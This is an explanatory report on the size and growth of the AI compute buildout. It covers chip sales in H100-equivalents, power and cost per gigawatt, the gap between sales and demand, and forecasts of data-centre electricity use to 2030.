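# Data-centre chip demand and how to judge whether the AI compute buildout is large

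## What is being counted when people speak of a compute buildout?

The AI compute buildout is the worldwide purchase of chips for artificial intelligence and the construction of data centres to run them. "Compute" means computing capacity. Hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres (such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta), lead the buildout. They keep part of the capacity for their own products and rent out the rest, including to AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. News reports give the buildout's size in chips, gigawatts, terawatt-hours or dollars, so comparing two reports usually requires converting the figures to the same unit.

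The basic component is the accelerator, or AI chip, a processor that performs huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. These operations make up most of the work of training and running an AI model. The leading examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. At full load one chip draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a countertop microwave, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public databases of chip sales and data centres. Chip companies seldom disclose exact sales, so much of the public discussion relies on Epoch AI's estimates.

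Besides accelerators, a data centre's servers contain ordinary processors, storage and networking parts, and switches connect the servers to one another. The site also has cooling units, backup generators and a substation that connects it to the grid. In a breakdown based mainly on Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI estimates that a server draws 1.53 watts for each watt its accelerators use. Switches and management machines raise that by 14%, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses raise the result by another 40% at peak. The whole site therefore draws about 2.44 watts at peak for each watt its accelerators use, so about 41% of its power reaches them.

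The phrase "a one-gigawatt data centre" is ambiguous because it can refer to IT power, which covers only the computers, or facility power, which also includes cooling and other overheads. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else. By Epoch AI's count, the 99 sites in that database have 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power.

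### The four measures

Counting chips one by one misleads, because chips differ so much. Amazon's Trainium2 can perform about two-thirds as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, while Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many. Analysts therefore restate every chip as a number of H100s. The H100-equivalent, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it, compares peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision number format that AI developers now use widely:

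H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵

Two industry practices can lead people to double a count by accident. Nvidia normally advertises speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that doubles the figure on the data sheet but that most AI work cannot use. It also sells the GB200, a "superchip" that contains two GPUs, so a shipment of 36 superchips can also be counted as 72 GPUs.

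Even a correct count of H100-equivalents measures only theoretical arithmetic speed. Running a model also depends on how fast memory supplies data to the chip and how fast chips exchange data, and these have not improved at the same rate as arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists a November 2026 finding that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents remain the most practical common unit, but they are a poor guide to how many users or agents the chips can serve.

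A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. It measures the rate at which a site can draw electricity, so it is the natural unit for power stations and grid connections. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures the electricity used over some period. A site that drew one gigawatt for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 8.76 TWh. Real sites use less, since their average draw is typically 60–80% of capacity. Comparing data-centre capacity directly with a country's average consumption therefore overstates the data centres' share.

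Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, servers, buildings and power equipment, so it is broader than chip spending. A hyperscaler's reported capex is broader still because it includes whatever else the company builds. Estimates of chip spending also depend on how the chips are priced. Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large margin, but prices Google's and Amazon's own chips at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. A dollar Google spends on its TPUs therefore seems to buy more than it would for an outside customer.

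### One gigawatt in other units

For recent Nvidia hardware, one gigawatt of IT power converts roughly as follows.

| Measure | Per gigawatt of IT power | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | about 500,000 | 1,000–1,200 watts per chip; 1.74 watts of IT power per chip watt |
| H100-equivalents | about 1.2 million | the same chips at their peak 8-bit speed |
| Capital cost | about $38 billion | $26 billion for servers and networks, $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works |
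| Electricity | about 7 TWh a year | average load at 71% of capacity; average PUE of 1.14 |

Dividing one billion watts by 1,000 watts per chip and by the overhead of 1.74 (1.53 × 1.14) gives about 575,000 chips. Nvidia's GB200 generation uses closer to 1,200 watts per chip, which lowers the count to about 480,000.

Real sites provide a check on the second row. Colossus 2, the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has an estimated 1.475 million H100-equivalents on 1,246 megawatts of IT power, or 1.18 million per gigawatt. The estimate for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is 1.24 million per gigawatt. Epoch AI often lacks a chip count and infers one from the power, which weakens the check. Abilene is better evidence because its developer, Crusoe, has published figures for both chips and power.

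The ratio also depends heavily on the chip. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which runs Trainium2 chips, has only about 0.8 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. The 1.2 million figure is also too high for the world's whole stock, which includes many older chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put that stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, with the chips alone drawing over 10 GW. With server and network overheads included, the average is roughly 0.9 million per gigawatt.

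Published figures diverge most on cost per gigawatt, partly because they use different denominators. In November 2025 Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave $44 billion per gigawatt; the methodology now gives $38 billion. Most of that difference comes from the denominator rather than a fall in price. The earlier figure was per gigawatt of *server* power, and dividing it by 1.14 to include the 14% overhead for other IT equipment gives $38.6 billion. For much the same data centre, the cost per gigawatt of *facility* power is about $30 billion.

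Other differences between estimates are real. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reported that the broker Bernstein estimated about $35 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia had told investors $50–60 billion. Bernstein attributed the gap to Nvidia looking ahead to later, more expensive generations of chips. The manufacturer Foxconn's estimate for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems, reported in Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, also suggests that newer generations will cost more. So $38 billion is a fair figure for sites already running, but probably too low for those that will open with the next generation of chips.

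The electricity row follows Epoch AI's model of a typical American hyperscaler site, whose inputs give 8.76 × 0.71 × 1.14, or 7.1 TWh a year. At the model's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the annual bill is about $590 million. That is about 7% of the site's annual cost of $8.5 billion, which includes the capital cost spread over the life of the equipment. Epoch AI has said that a one-gigawatt site draws enough electricity for around a million American homes. But Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, says an average household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, and at that rate 7.1 TWh would supply about 670,000 homes.

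### Sold, running and announced

Annual sales are the chips or capacity added in a year, which factories must produce and buyers must pay for. The installed stock is everything added so far and not yet retired, and it shows how much computing the world can do. A headline about "AI compute growth" may refer to either one.

Chips also take time to start running after they are sold. Epoch AI's sales database aims to count chips delivered and ready to install, but You, Somala and Edelman (2025) warn in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* that a chipmaker may book revenue well before a customer has its chips online. The cloud company CoreWeave put its installation time at about three months in May 2025, and at "within weeks" by late that year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that buyers had received about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of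 which about 16 million were running if the lag was one quarter, or 12 million if it was two. Even a short lag matters because the market is growing so fast. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows by about a quarter every three months, so a three-month lag means that about a fifth of it is not yet running.

Announced capacity is much further from what has been built. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie's *US data centre developers prioritise existing project pipelines* counted 331 GW of disclosed data-centre capacity in the United States in early 2026, 43% of it under active development. By comparison, nearly 6 GW came online in 2025, according to the data firm Sightline Climate in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Sightline also found that up to 11 GW due in 2026 showed no sign of construction, while 5 GW was being built. Construction typically takes 12 to 18 months,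 so much of the 11 GW would be late.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, rejects that account. It says its satellite images show more than 5 GW under construction at the two largest hyperscalers alone. If so, Sightline's 5 GW is a minimum and the delays are smaller than the headlines suggested. Either way, plans total hundreds of gigawatts, while less than 10 GW is completed in a year.

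Large sites also open in stages, and press releases tend to give the final size. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin is the largest that Epoch AI tracks by planned capacity, at about 2.3 GW of IT power. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected the whole campus to be running by September 2027. A year later, its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gave the date as the second quarter of 2028. Epoch AI expects about one in five of the IT power estimates in that ranking to be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

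### Growth rates and doubling times

Some sources state growth as a yearly multiple and others as a doubling time. If a quantity multiplies by g each year, then

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. For g = 2.5 this is 12 × 0.693 ÷ 0.916, or about 9 months, which is the pace Epoch AI reports for the computing capacity added each quarter since 2024. In the other direction, g = 2 raised to the power (12 ÷ doubling time in months). A small change in doubling time makes a large difference over several years: doubling every 12 months gives a 32-fold rise in five years, and doubling every 9 months gives about 100-fold. Percentages cause trouble too. Growth "to 2.5 times" is growth of 150%, not 250%.

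Two identities connect the growth of dollars, compute and power. The compute that buyers get in a year equals the dollars they spend on chips times the compute each dollar buys, so

compute growth = spending growth × price-performance growth

with each term written as a yearly multiple. Suppose chip spending rises 70% in a year and a dollar buys 45% more compute. The compute sold then grows by 1.7 × 1.45, or about 2.5 times. The identity holds for annual sales and not for the stock, and it needs spending on chips. Total capex will do as a stand-in only while chips keep a steady share of it.

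Price-performance also moves in jumps. Epoch AI finds that compute bought per dollar rose about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. But it barely changed until mid-2024, then grew at an annual rate of nearly 100% as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A single-year forecast based on the average could easily be far off.

That 49% is in constant 2025 dollars, which exclude inflation. In nominal dollars, the figure is 45%. Company accounts, capex reports and guidance are in nominal dollars, so 45% is the right figure to use with them. Multiplying nominal spending growth by 1.49 counts inflation as extra computing power. The error is under 3% in one year but reaches about 15% over five.

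For electricity the relation is

power growth = compute growth ÷ growth in energy efficiency

where energy efficiency means compute per watt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page supplies a neat example. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every 7 months, and the record for IT power every 10 months. Those are yearly multiples of about 3.3 and 2.3, and the first divided by the second implies that efficiency improved by some 43% a year. Epoch AI's separate estimate for leading chips is roughly 40%. The agreement is partly built in, since Epoch AI often works out a site's compute from its power and the likely chip type.

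The efficiency term varies. In an earlier dataset covering 2019 to 2025, Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, while their power needs and hardware costs each doubled every year. By the two identities, compute per watt and compute per dollar each improved by only 25% a year.

Compute per dollar and compute per watt have been improving at about the same rate, so the number of watts per dollar of chips has stayed roughly flat. As long as that continues, annual chip spending and the power needed for each year's new chips will grow at about the same rate, so a growth forecast for one will also roughly apply to the other.

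### What happens if sales stop growing

The stock of computing capacity keeps growing even when annual sales are flat, and much confusion about a possible slowdown comes from missing this. For example, if the stock has been growing 2.5 times a year with no retirements and now stands at 100, it was 40 a year ago. Last year's sales were therefore 60, or 60% of the total. If sales stay at 60 a year, the stock rises to 160 next year (up 60%), 220 the year after (up 37.5%) and 280 in the third year (up 27%). Growth slows each year, but the world's computing capacity more than doubles in two years without any increase in annual sales.

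Flat *spending* slows growth even less, because each dollar buys more compute over time. If price-performance keeps improving by 45% a year, the same spending adds 87 units in the first year and 126 in the second, so the stock grows by 87% and then 67%.

Retirements have little effect on this at first. If chips last five years, those retired this year come from a stock that was about 1% of today's size. Retirements would begin to matter after several years of flat sales, when the large recent purchases reached the end of their lives and a growing share of each year's chips went to replacing them.

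## How fast have AI chip purchases grown, and do they measure demand?

Estimates of how much hardware chipmakers have sold are based on the revenue they report each quarter. Two widely quoted growth rates, 3.3 and 2.5 times a year, come from Epoch AI's version of this calculation. The evidence for it is good for Nvidia but patchy for other chipmakers.

### From revenue to chip counts

Nvidia is the largest seller of AI chips and discloses the most about them. Epoch AI starts with the "compute" revenue in Nvidia's accounts, which excludes gaming chips, car chips and networking equipment. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, compute revenue was $102.3 billion of the data-centre division's $115.3 billion. Epoch AI assumes that 1–5% of compute revenue is from software and cloud services and the rest is from hardware.

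It then divides each quarter's revenue among chip models. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives discuss the split in some detail on earnings calls. It divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price to get the number of chips, then multiplies by the chip's 8-bit speed relative to the H100's to get H100-equivalents.

Dividing revenue by price gives an estimate of how many chips were sold. For example, Nvidia sold $11 billion of products from Blackwell, the generation after the H100, in the quarter that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI puts the price at $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, and at $37,000 each, that revenue represents about 300,000 chips. Two of the quarter's three months were in 2024, so about 200,000 of those chips fall in the last calendar quarter of that year. Epoch AI's January 2026 data table lists 201,198. At roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip,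 that is about half a million H100-equivalents.

Price is the least reliable input. H100 prices in press reports range from about $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some are for the chip alone and others are the chip's share of the price of a complete server. Epoch AI assumes $25,000–32,000 for 2024 and $22,000–30,000 for 2025, which are ranges wide enough to allow for Nvidia's sales of complete servers.

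Nvidia has given one set of figures to check Epoch AI's model against. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells through October 2025, excluding China. The model's estimates are 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Each Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the model's total compute is about 7% too low, which is close for an outside estimate. The model undercounts only the newest chips, so if anything it makes recent growth look slightly too slow.

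There is less evidence on other companies. Broadcom, which turns Google's TPU designs into finished chips, reports its revenue from AI chips. You et al. estimate Google's part of that revenue, then divide it by a price calculated from the cost of a TPU's components and Broadcom's profit margin. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in general-purpose AI chips, combines its AI chip revenue with revenue from ordinary server processors in its accounts. The estimate for AMD therefore relies heavily on one disclosure, that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024.

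You and colleagues estimated a total of 2–3 million Amazon Trainium2 chips, based on two campuses that held about 1.3 million, which they judged to be roughly half of the total. Epoch AI has since switched mainly to a figure that Amazon disclosed. For Huawei, You and colleagues combine other analysts' counts, which for 2025 range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (SemiAnalysis). They favour the higher count, but the choice makes little difference to the world total, because even 800,000 Huawei chips are equivalent to only 530,000 H100s, or about 4% of that year's sales.

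The dataset omits the AI chips that Meta and Microsoft make for their own use, though Epoch AI notes that they make far fewer than Google and Amazon. It also omits gaming GPUs, which some AI developers use, and everything Nvidia sold before 2022. It has no separate entry for the L40, a cheaper Nvidia data-centre chip, so the L40's revenue is included in the counts for other models.

The Epoch AI table gives a central estimate of 422,000 H100s for the last quarter of 2023, with a 90% range of 356,000 to 501,000. The range for Google's TPU v5e is wider, at 289,000 to 507,000, and Amazon's entries have no range.

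Growth rates are more reliable than these levels. If Epoch AI sets every price 15% too high, it undercounts chips by the same proportion in every quarter, and the growth rate does not change. Errors that vary over time distort the growth rate, especially when a new generation of chips is replacing an old one and Epoch AI has to estimate both how revenue splits between them and the new chip's price.

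### Why Epoch AI has published both 3.3 and 2.5

The compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Epoch AI adds that the apparent slowdown may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

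In January 2026 Epoch AI had published a faster rate of 3.3 times a year since 2022, a doubling every seven months. Epoch AI fitted that trend to quarterly sales too, as Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, so the two estimates measure the same quantity over different periods. Epoch AI described the trend as growth in "total available computing capacity", though that sounds like the installed stock.

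Quarterly totals from the January table give a different growth trend depending on whether it starts in 2022 or 2024, because sales jumped in 2023. Nvidia's quarterly sales hardly moved during 2022, going from about 71,000 H100-equivalents in the second quarter to 77,000 in the fourth. Over the following year, combined quarterly sales by Nvidia and Google rose from 91,000 to 534,000.

If sales grow sixfold in one year and 2.5 times in each of the next two, they grow 37.5 times in total, or an average of just over 3.3 times a year. Sales could therefore have grown 2.5 times a year throughout 2024 and 2025 and still have produced the January figure. So the drop from 3.3 to 2.5 is not evidence that buyers slowed down during 2026.

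A gap in the early data may also have pushed the January figure up. AMD, Amazon and Huawei first appear in the table in the first quarter of 2024, when they account for a quarter of the compute. The recorded total rises 73% in that quarter, but the combined total for Nvidia and Google rises only 30%. Some of the difference is real, because AMD's MI300X had only just gone on sale and Amazon's volumes were probably low before 2024. If the whole difference came from missing data, and Epoch AI made no correction, it would have inflated the 3.3 figure by roughly a tenth. The 2.5 figure avoids the problem because all these companies are in the data from the start of 2024.

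| Quantity | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of Nvidia chips | since 2019 | 2.3 times |
| Compute sold per quarter, all makers | since 2022 (January 2026 estimate) | 3.3 times |
| Compute sold per quarter, all makers | 2023 only | about 6 times |
| Compute added in the year, all makers | 2025 against 2024 | 2.7 times |
| Compute sold per quarter, all makers | since 2024 (October 2026 estimate) | 2.5 times |

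The 2.3 in the first row is an older Epoch AI estimate that averages the start of the H100 boom with several years of slower growth. To tell whether growth is speeding up or slowing down, it is better to compare rates for separate periods, such as 2023 and the years since, than long averages that overlap.

The total stock of compute and annual sales can also grow at different rates. Epoch AI counts 2.7 times as much compute bought in 2025 as in 2024, while the stock tripled. After a surge in sales, a year's purchases are large compared with everything bought before, so the stock grows faster than sales for a while. If sales keep multiplying by 2.5 each year, the stock's growth will approach the same rate.

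### How much of the growth is extra spending

Dividing the annual growth factor of 2.5 by the growth in price-performance gives the growth in spending. Epoch AI's figure for price-performance growth is 49% a year in constant dollars, so spending on chips grew about 68% a year after inflation (2.5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 1.68), or 72% in nominal dollars. On a logarithmic scale, which is the fair way to divide a product between its factors, spending accounts for a little under three-fifths of the growth and cheaper compute for the rest.

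This split is approximate. Across the 90% interval for price-performance, real spending growth could be between 51% and 84%. The two estimates also cover different periods, one ending in 2025 and the other in 2026, and the split varies from year to year.

The growth in purchased compute in 2023, for example, came mostly from higher spending. At the fixed chip prices in the January table, quarterly spending rose 4.5-fold, from $2.8 billion at the end of 2022 to $12.6 billion a year later. Compute per dollar rose by only about a third, mainly from H100s replacing older A100s. Since then, better chips have accounted for a much larger share of the growth.

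If price-performance stopped improving, buyers would have to increase their spending 2.5-fold every year to keep compute sales growing at the present rate.

### Nvidia and Google in 2026

Nvidia's latest results show spending growing faster than that 72%. In the quarter that ended October 25, 2026, Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110% from a year earlier. Total revenue was $115.8 billion, up 20% from the previous quarter.

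How much extra compute this bought depends on the price of compute. Nvidia's compute sales roughly tripled if a nominal dollar bought 45% more compute than a year before, the average gain for 2023–2025, and grew 2.1-fold if it bought the same amount. The lower figure is plausible because most buyers had already switched from Hopper to Blackwell by autumn 2025, leaving less to gain from that switch over the following year. Data-centre revenue also includes networking, which may not grow at the same rate as chip sales.

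Nvidia's Rubin chips will probably change the relationship between spending and compute again. Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), nearly a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. In a single quarter in early 2025, Blackwell went from about a third of data-centre revenue to nearly 70% of compute revenue. If Rubin spreads nearly as fast and offers a similar improvement per dollar, compute sales will outpace spending by more than usual in 2027. Higher prices could reduce that gain, since rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for its next fiscal year.

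Shipments of Google's chips are growing faster, from a smaller base. Somala and You (2026) estimate in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, some 65% more than in the second. The newer TPUs are also more powerful, so the total compute shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. The January table puts TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2024 at about 183,000 H100-equivalents, which implies growth of about elevenfold in two years, or 3.3 times a year. One quarter's doubling is a poor guide to the trend, though, because a new TPU model can concentrate deliveries in a single quarter.

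Broadcom also reports fast growth. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* gives the company's AI chip revenue as $16.7 billion for the third fiscal quarter, up 221%, with a forecast of $21.7 billion for the fourth. These figures cover more than TPUs, because Broadcom also designs chips for other companies and sells networking parts.

Nvidia still dominates chip revenue. Adding Broadcom's revenue to Nvidia's raises yearly growth only from 110% to about 120%, and the two companies' quarters cover slightly different dates. The effect is larger when measured in compute, because Google pays much less per H100-equivalent for its TPUs than Nvidia's customers pay for GPUs. A count based on Nvidia alone would miss a growing part of the market.

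### Why capacity for agents grew faster

Li (2026) found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. An agent is a model that works through a long task step by step, for example by writing and testing software. Inference means running a model after it has been trained. Li's comparison uses Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI says accounts for memory and for communication between chips, as well as arithmetic speed.

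Inference speed is often limited by how fast a chip can read from memory rather than how fast it can do arithmetic. For each token (a short piece of a word) that a language model produces, the chip must read the model's parameters and stored results from the conversation so far, known as the KV cache. If memory cannot supply this data quickly enough, the chip's arithmetic units sit idle, and making them faster does not speed up inference.

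Agents add to the load. At each step an agent works from a record of everything it has done so far, most of which the model has already processed. Storing the results of that processing for reuse saves a great deal of arithmetic, but the stored results take up scarce high-bandwidth memory, and operators have to move them between chips or to slower storage and back. SemiAnalysis therefore calls agentic inference "inherently a systems problem".

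Newer hardware has improved most in these respects. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, yet it counts as one H100-equivalent because its arithmetic is no faster. Nvidia's B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory than the B200, which it replaced as the best-selling Blackwell chip. Most Blackwell chips also come in racks that link 72 of them closely, which makes it easier to spread one model and its stored results across many chips.

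Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 shows that the average H100-equivalent became about 77% better at running agents in a year. Epoch AI points out that H100-equivalents are most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the limit, so this gain doesn't make the 2.6 wrong.

### When sales differ from demand

Sales equal demand only when suppliers can deliver everything customers want at the current price. During a shortage, sales measure how much suppliers produced. Epoch AI's researchers describe a widespread shortage of H100s in 2023, so that year's sixfold growth reflects how fast Nvidia and its suppliers expanded production as much as how fast demand rose. Governments can also hold sales below demand. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of its H20 chip, made for China, in one quarter of 2025 before US export controls stopped those sales.

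A shortage shows that demand is higher than sales, but not that it is growing faster. If buyers always want 30% more than suppliers can deliver, demand and sales grow at the same rate. Sales understate the growth of demand only while the shortage is getting worse. When the shortage eases, sales can keep rising while suppliers work through the backlog, even if new demand has stopped growing.

Other practices make demand look stronger than it is. A customer who expects to wait may place the same order with two suppliers and cancel one later. Another may pay in advance to keep a place in the queue, or take delivery before its data centre is ready. Duplicate orders inflate order books more than sales, since the cancelled order never ships. Sales are therefore a more conservative measure of demand than orders or announcements.

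Broadcom's deals show how far announcements can exceed sales. OpenAI has agreed to deploy 10 gigawatts of computing capacity with Broadcom by 2029, but Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, described a contractual commitment for only 1.3 gigawatts of it, in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Meta expects to deploy 3 gigawatts by the end of 2028 and has ordered 1 gigawatt, with deliveries starting in the second half of 2027. Broadcom will count this capacity as sales only when the chips ship.

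Financing backed by chip suppliers can increase sales or bring them forward. Broadcom has worked with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to fund computing capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic, and CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that a first $35 billion for Anthropic closed in June 2026. Anthropic presumably wants the chips, but without the financing it might have bought fewer or bought them later. Nvidia also rents back some of the chips it sells to cloud companies. The amounts were small in 2024, since cloud and software together made up about $2 billion of Nvidia's roughly $100 billion in revenue.

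### Rental prices, usage limits and Nvidia's commitments

Rental prices are a good test of whether companies have bought more chips than they need. Owners can rent out idle chips, so a glut should push rents down even while sales are still rising. In the spring of 2026, however, the business newsletter FutureParty reported that rents for Blackwell chips had nearly doubled. A newsletter is weak evidence for the exact size of the increase, and rents may have risen because a few customers urgently needed chips while others held spare capacity under long contracts. Even so, such a large increase is hard to reconcile with a large surplus at that time.

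Usage limits and missed business also suggest that demand for compute exceeds supply. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* describes Anthropic changing its terms to discourage heavy use at peak hours, Amazon blaming "capacity constraints" for holding back its growth, and OpenAI passing up opportunities because it lacked compute. It also reports that weekly token use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, quadrupled between January and March 2026. Capacity that grows 4.6 times a year would rise by less than a third in two months. However, OpenRouter handles only part of the market, and some of its growth may have come from customers switching to it.

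In a study of global inference capacity, *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) also found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Developers have taken limits on their own use as signs of a shortage, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. But these limits are weaker evidence than rents. Many users pay a flat monthly fee, so an extra request costs them nothing and they will make some that are worth very little. A company might ration these requests even if it could easily buy more chips. The limits show unmet demand at the price users pay now, which may not cover the cost of serving them.

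In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Evans accepts that capacity has been short since 2022 but regards the present situation as temporary. He attributes the crunch of early 2026 to a sudden rise in the use of AI for software development. Meanwhile, a trillion dollars or more of data-centre spending is on its way, and inference is getting more efficient. These are fair reasons not to project the conditions of spring 2026 into the future, but they do not show that buyers had bought more chips than they needed by then. In November 2026, Epoch AI still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply.

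The shortage has not helped every chip. You et al. report that demand for AMD's MI325X was unexpectedly weak in the first half of 2025, and that its timing relative to Nvidia's B200 hurt it. Buyers want chips that perform competitively and work with their software, so demand for compute does not necessarily mean demand for every chip a factory can make.

Nvidia's commitments show how much demand the largest seller expects. Shilov reported in November 2026 that they had risen about 40%, from $279 billion to $390 billion. These are mostly promises to buy parts and manufacturing capacity, and Nvidia must honour them whether or not its customers keep ordering.

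The $390 billion in commitments would cover more than three years of Nvidia's production costs at the October quarter's rate. Nvidia spent about $29 billion that quarter to produce what it sold, based on revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%. If costs rose 20% every quarter, as revenue just did, the commitments would cover about a year and a half. So if most of the money is for parts Nvidia will need within two years, the company is planning for its sales to keep growing steeply.

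Nvidia's plans are worth taking seriously because it sees its customers' orders before anyone else does, but they are not independent evidence of demand. If customers have placed duplicate orders, Nvidia's forecasts will count the same demand twice. Nvidia also has reason to reserve scarce parts before its rivals can, and higher memory prices raise the dollar total without adding any chips. Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments at $540 billion, which includes commitments to customers as well as suppliers. Money that Nvidia promises to its customers may help pay for the purchases it later reports as sales.

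Nvidia's profit margin is a further sign that demand was still strong in the autumn of 2026. Its gross margin was 74.8% in the October quarter, against 73.4% a year earlier, so it doubled its revenue without cutting prices relative to costs. In September 2024, as the H100 shortage eased, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had recently cut the chip's price to between $20,000 and $23,000. If orders for 2027 overlap, Nvidia will still owe its suppliers for the parts, and it will have to cut prices again or hold unsold stock.

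## What capacity is forecast for 2030, and how good is the forecasters' record?

Forecasters expect the world's data centres to use two to three times as much power in 2030 as in 2025, or roughly 14–23% more each year. The compute sold in AI chips has been growing by 150% a year. Separating AI from other computing and allowing for chips becoming more efficient explains most of the gap, but the forecasts still imply that compute will grow more slowly than it does now.

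### Forecasts of electricity and capacity

The most widely cited forecast is in *Energy demand from AI*, published in April 2025 by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy. The IEA estimates that data centres used 415 TWh of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of world consumption. In its base case, they will use 945 TWh in 2030, just under 3%. Consumption by accelerated servers, which contain AI chips, will grow 30% a year, compared with 9% for conventional servers.

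The IEA's 2026 update hardly changed the forecast, even though investment and project pipelines had surged since the previous one. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 TWh for 2025 and 950 TWh for 2030. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, attributes the small change to bottlenecks in the supply of energy equipment and chips, which limit how much anyone can build in the next few years.

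The update also forecasts that AI-focused data centres will triple their consumption by 2030, while conventional ones will use 40% more. Together with the totals, these growth rates imply that AI-focused sites used about 170 TWh in 2025 and will use about 510 TWh in 2030, which would raise their share from about a third to just over half.

Gartner (2026), a technology research company, gives a lower starting figure and a higher forecast. It expects electricity consumption to rise from 447 TWh in 2025 to more than 1,200 TWh in 2030, and power capacity from 104 GW to 290 GW. Running 104 GW at full load all year would use 911 TWh, so the 2025 figures imply an average load of about half of capacity. That is below the 60–80% typical of individual sites, perhaps because the total includes many partly empty sites.

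This factor of two can make similar forecasts look incompatible. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (Huang, Deb and Zareipour, 2026) cites two forecasts of data-centre demand in the United States. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission expects 35 GW in 2030, while another forecast gives 74–132 GW in 2028. The commission seems to measure average load, because its figure for 2023 was 19 GW, which comes to 166 TWh over a full year, close to the 176 TWh that American data centres used. The other forecast's lower figure, 74 GW, goes with consumption of 325 TWh, which is an average load of 37 GW. That is close to the 35 GW the commission expects two years later.

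The consultancy McKinsey forecasts how much data-centre capacity customers will want. In its April 2025 "continued momentum" scenario, shown in *Data center demands*, demand rises from 82 GW in 2025 to 219 GW in 2030. AI workloads grow from 44 GW to 156 GW, and other workloads from 38 GW to 64 GW.

These forecasters disagree about how much of today's total is AI. McKinsey puts it at over half of capacity in 2025, but Gartner expects AI-optimised servers to account for only 31% of consumption in 2026. Definitions explain part of the gap, since McKinsey counts workloads and Gartner counts servers. The share matters to any forecast because AI is the fastest-growing part of the total.

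Dell'Oro, a market research firm, expects operators to add nearly 200 GW of capacity between 2025 and 2030 (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI buildout drives USD $120 billion data centre surge*). Gartner's forecast implies 186 GW of additions over the same years, and McKinsey's implies 137 GW. Dell'Oro's figure appears to be IT power, in which case the facilities would need more than 200 GW. The firm expects annual additions to grow fastest in 2026, then more slowly, but still by at least 10% a year to 2030.

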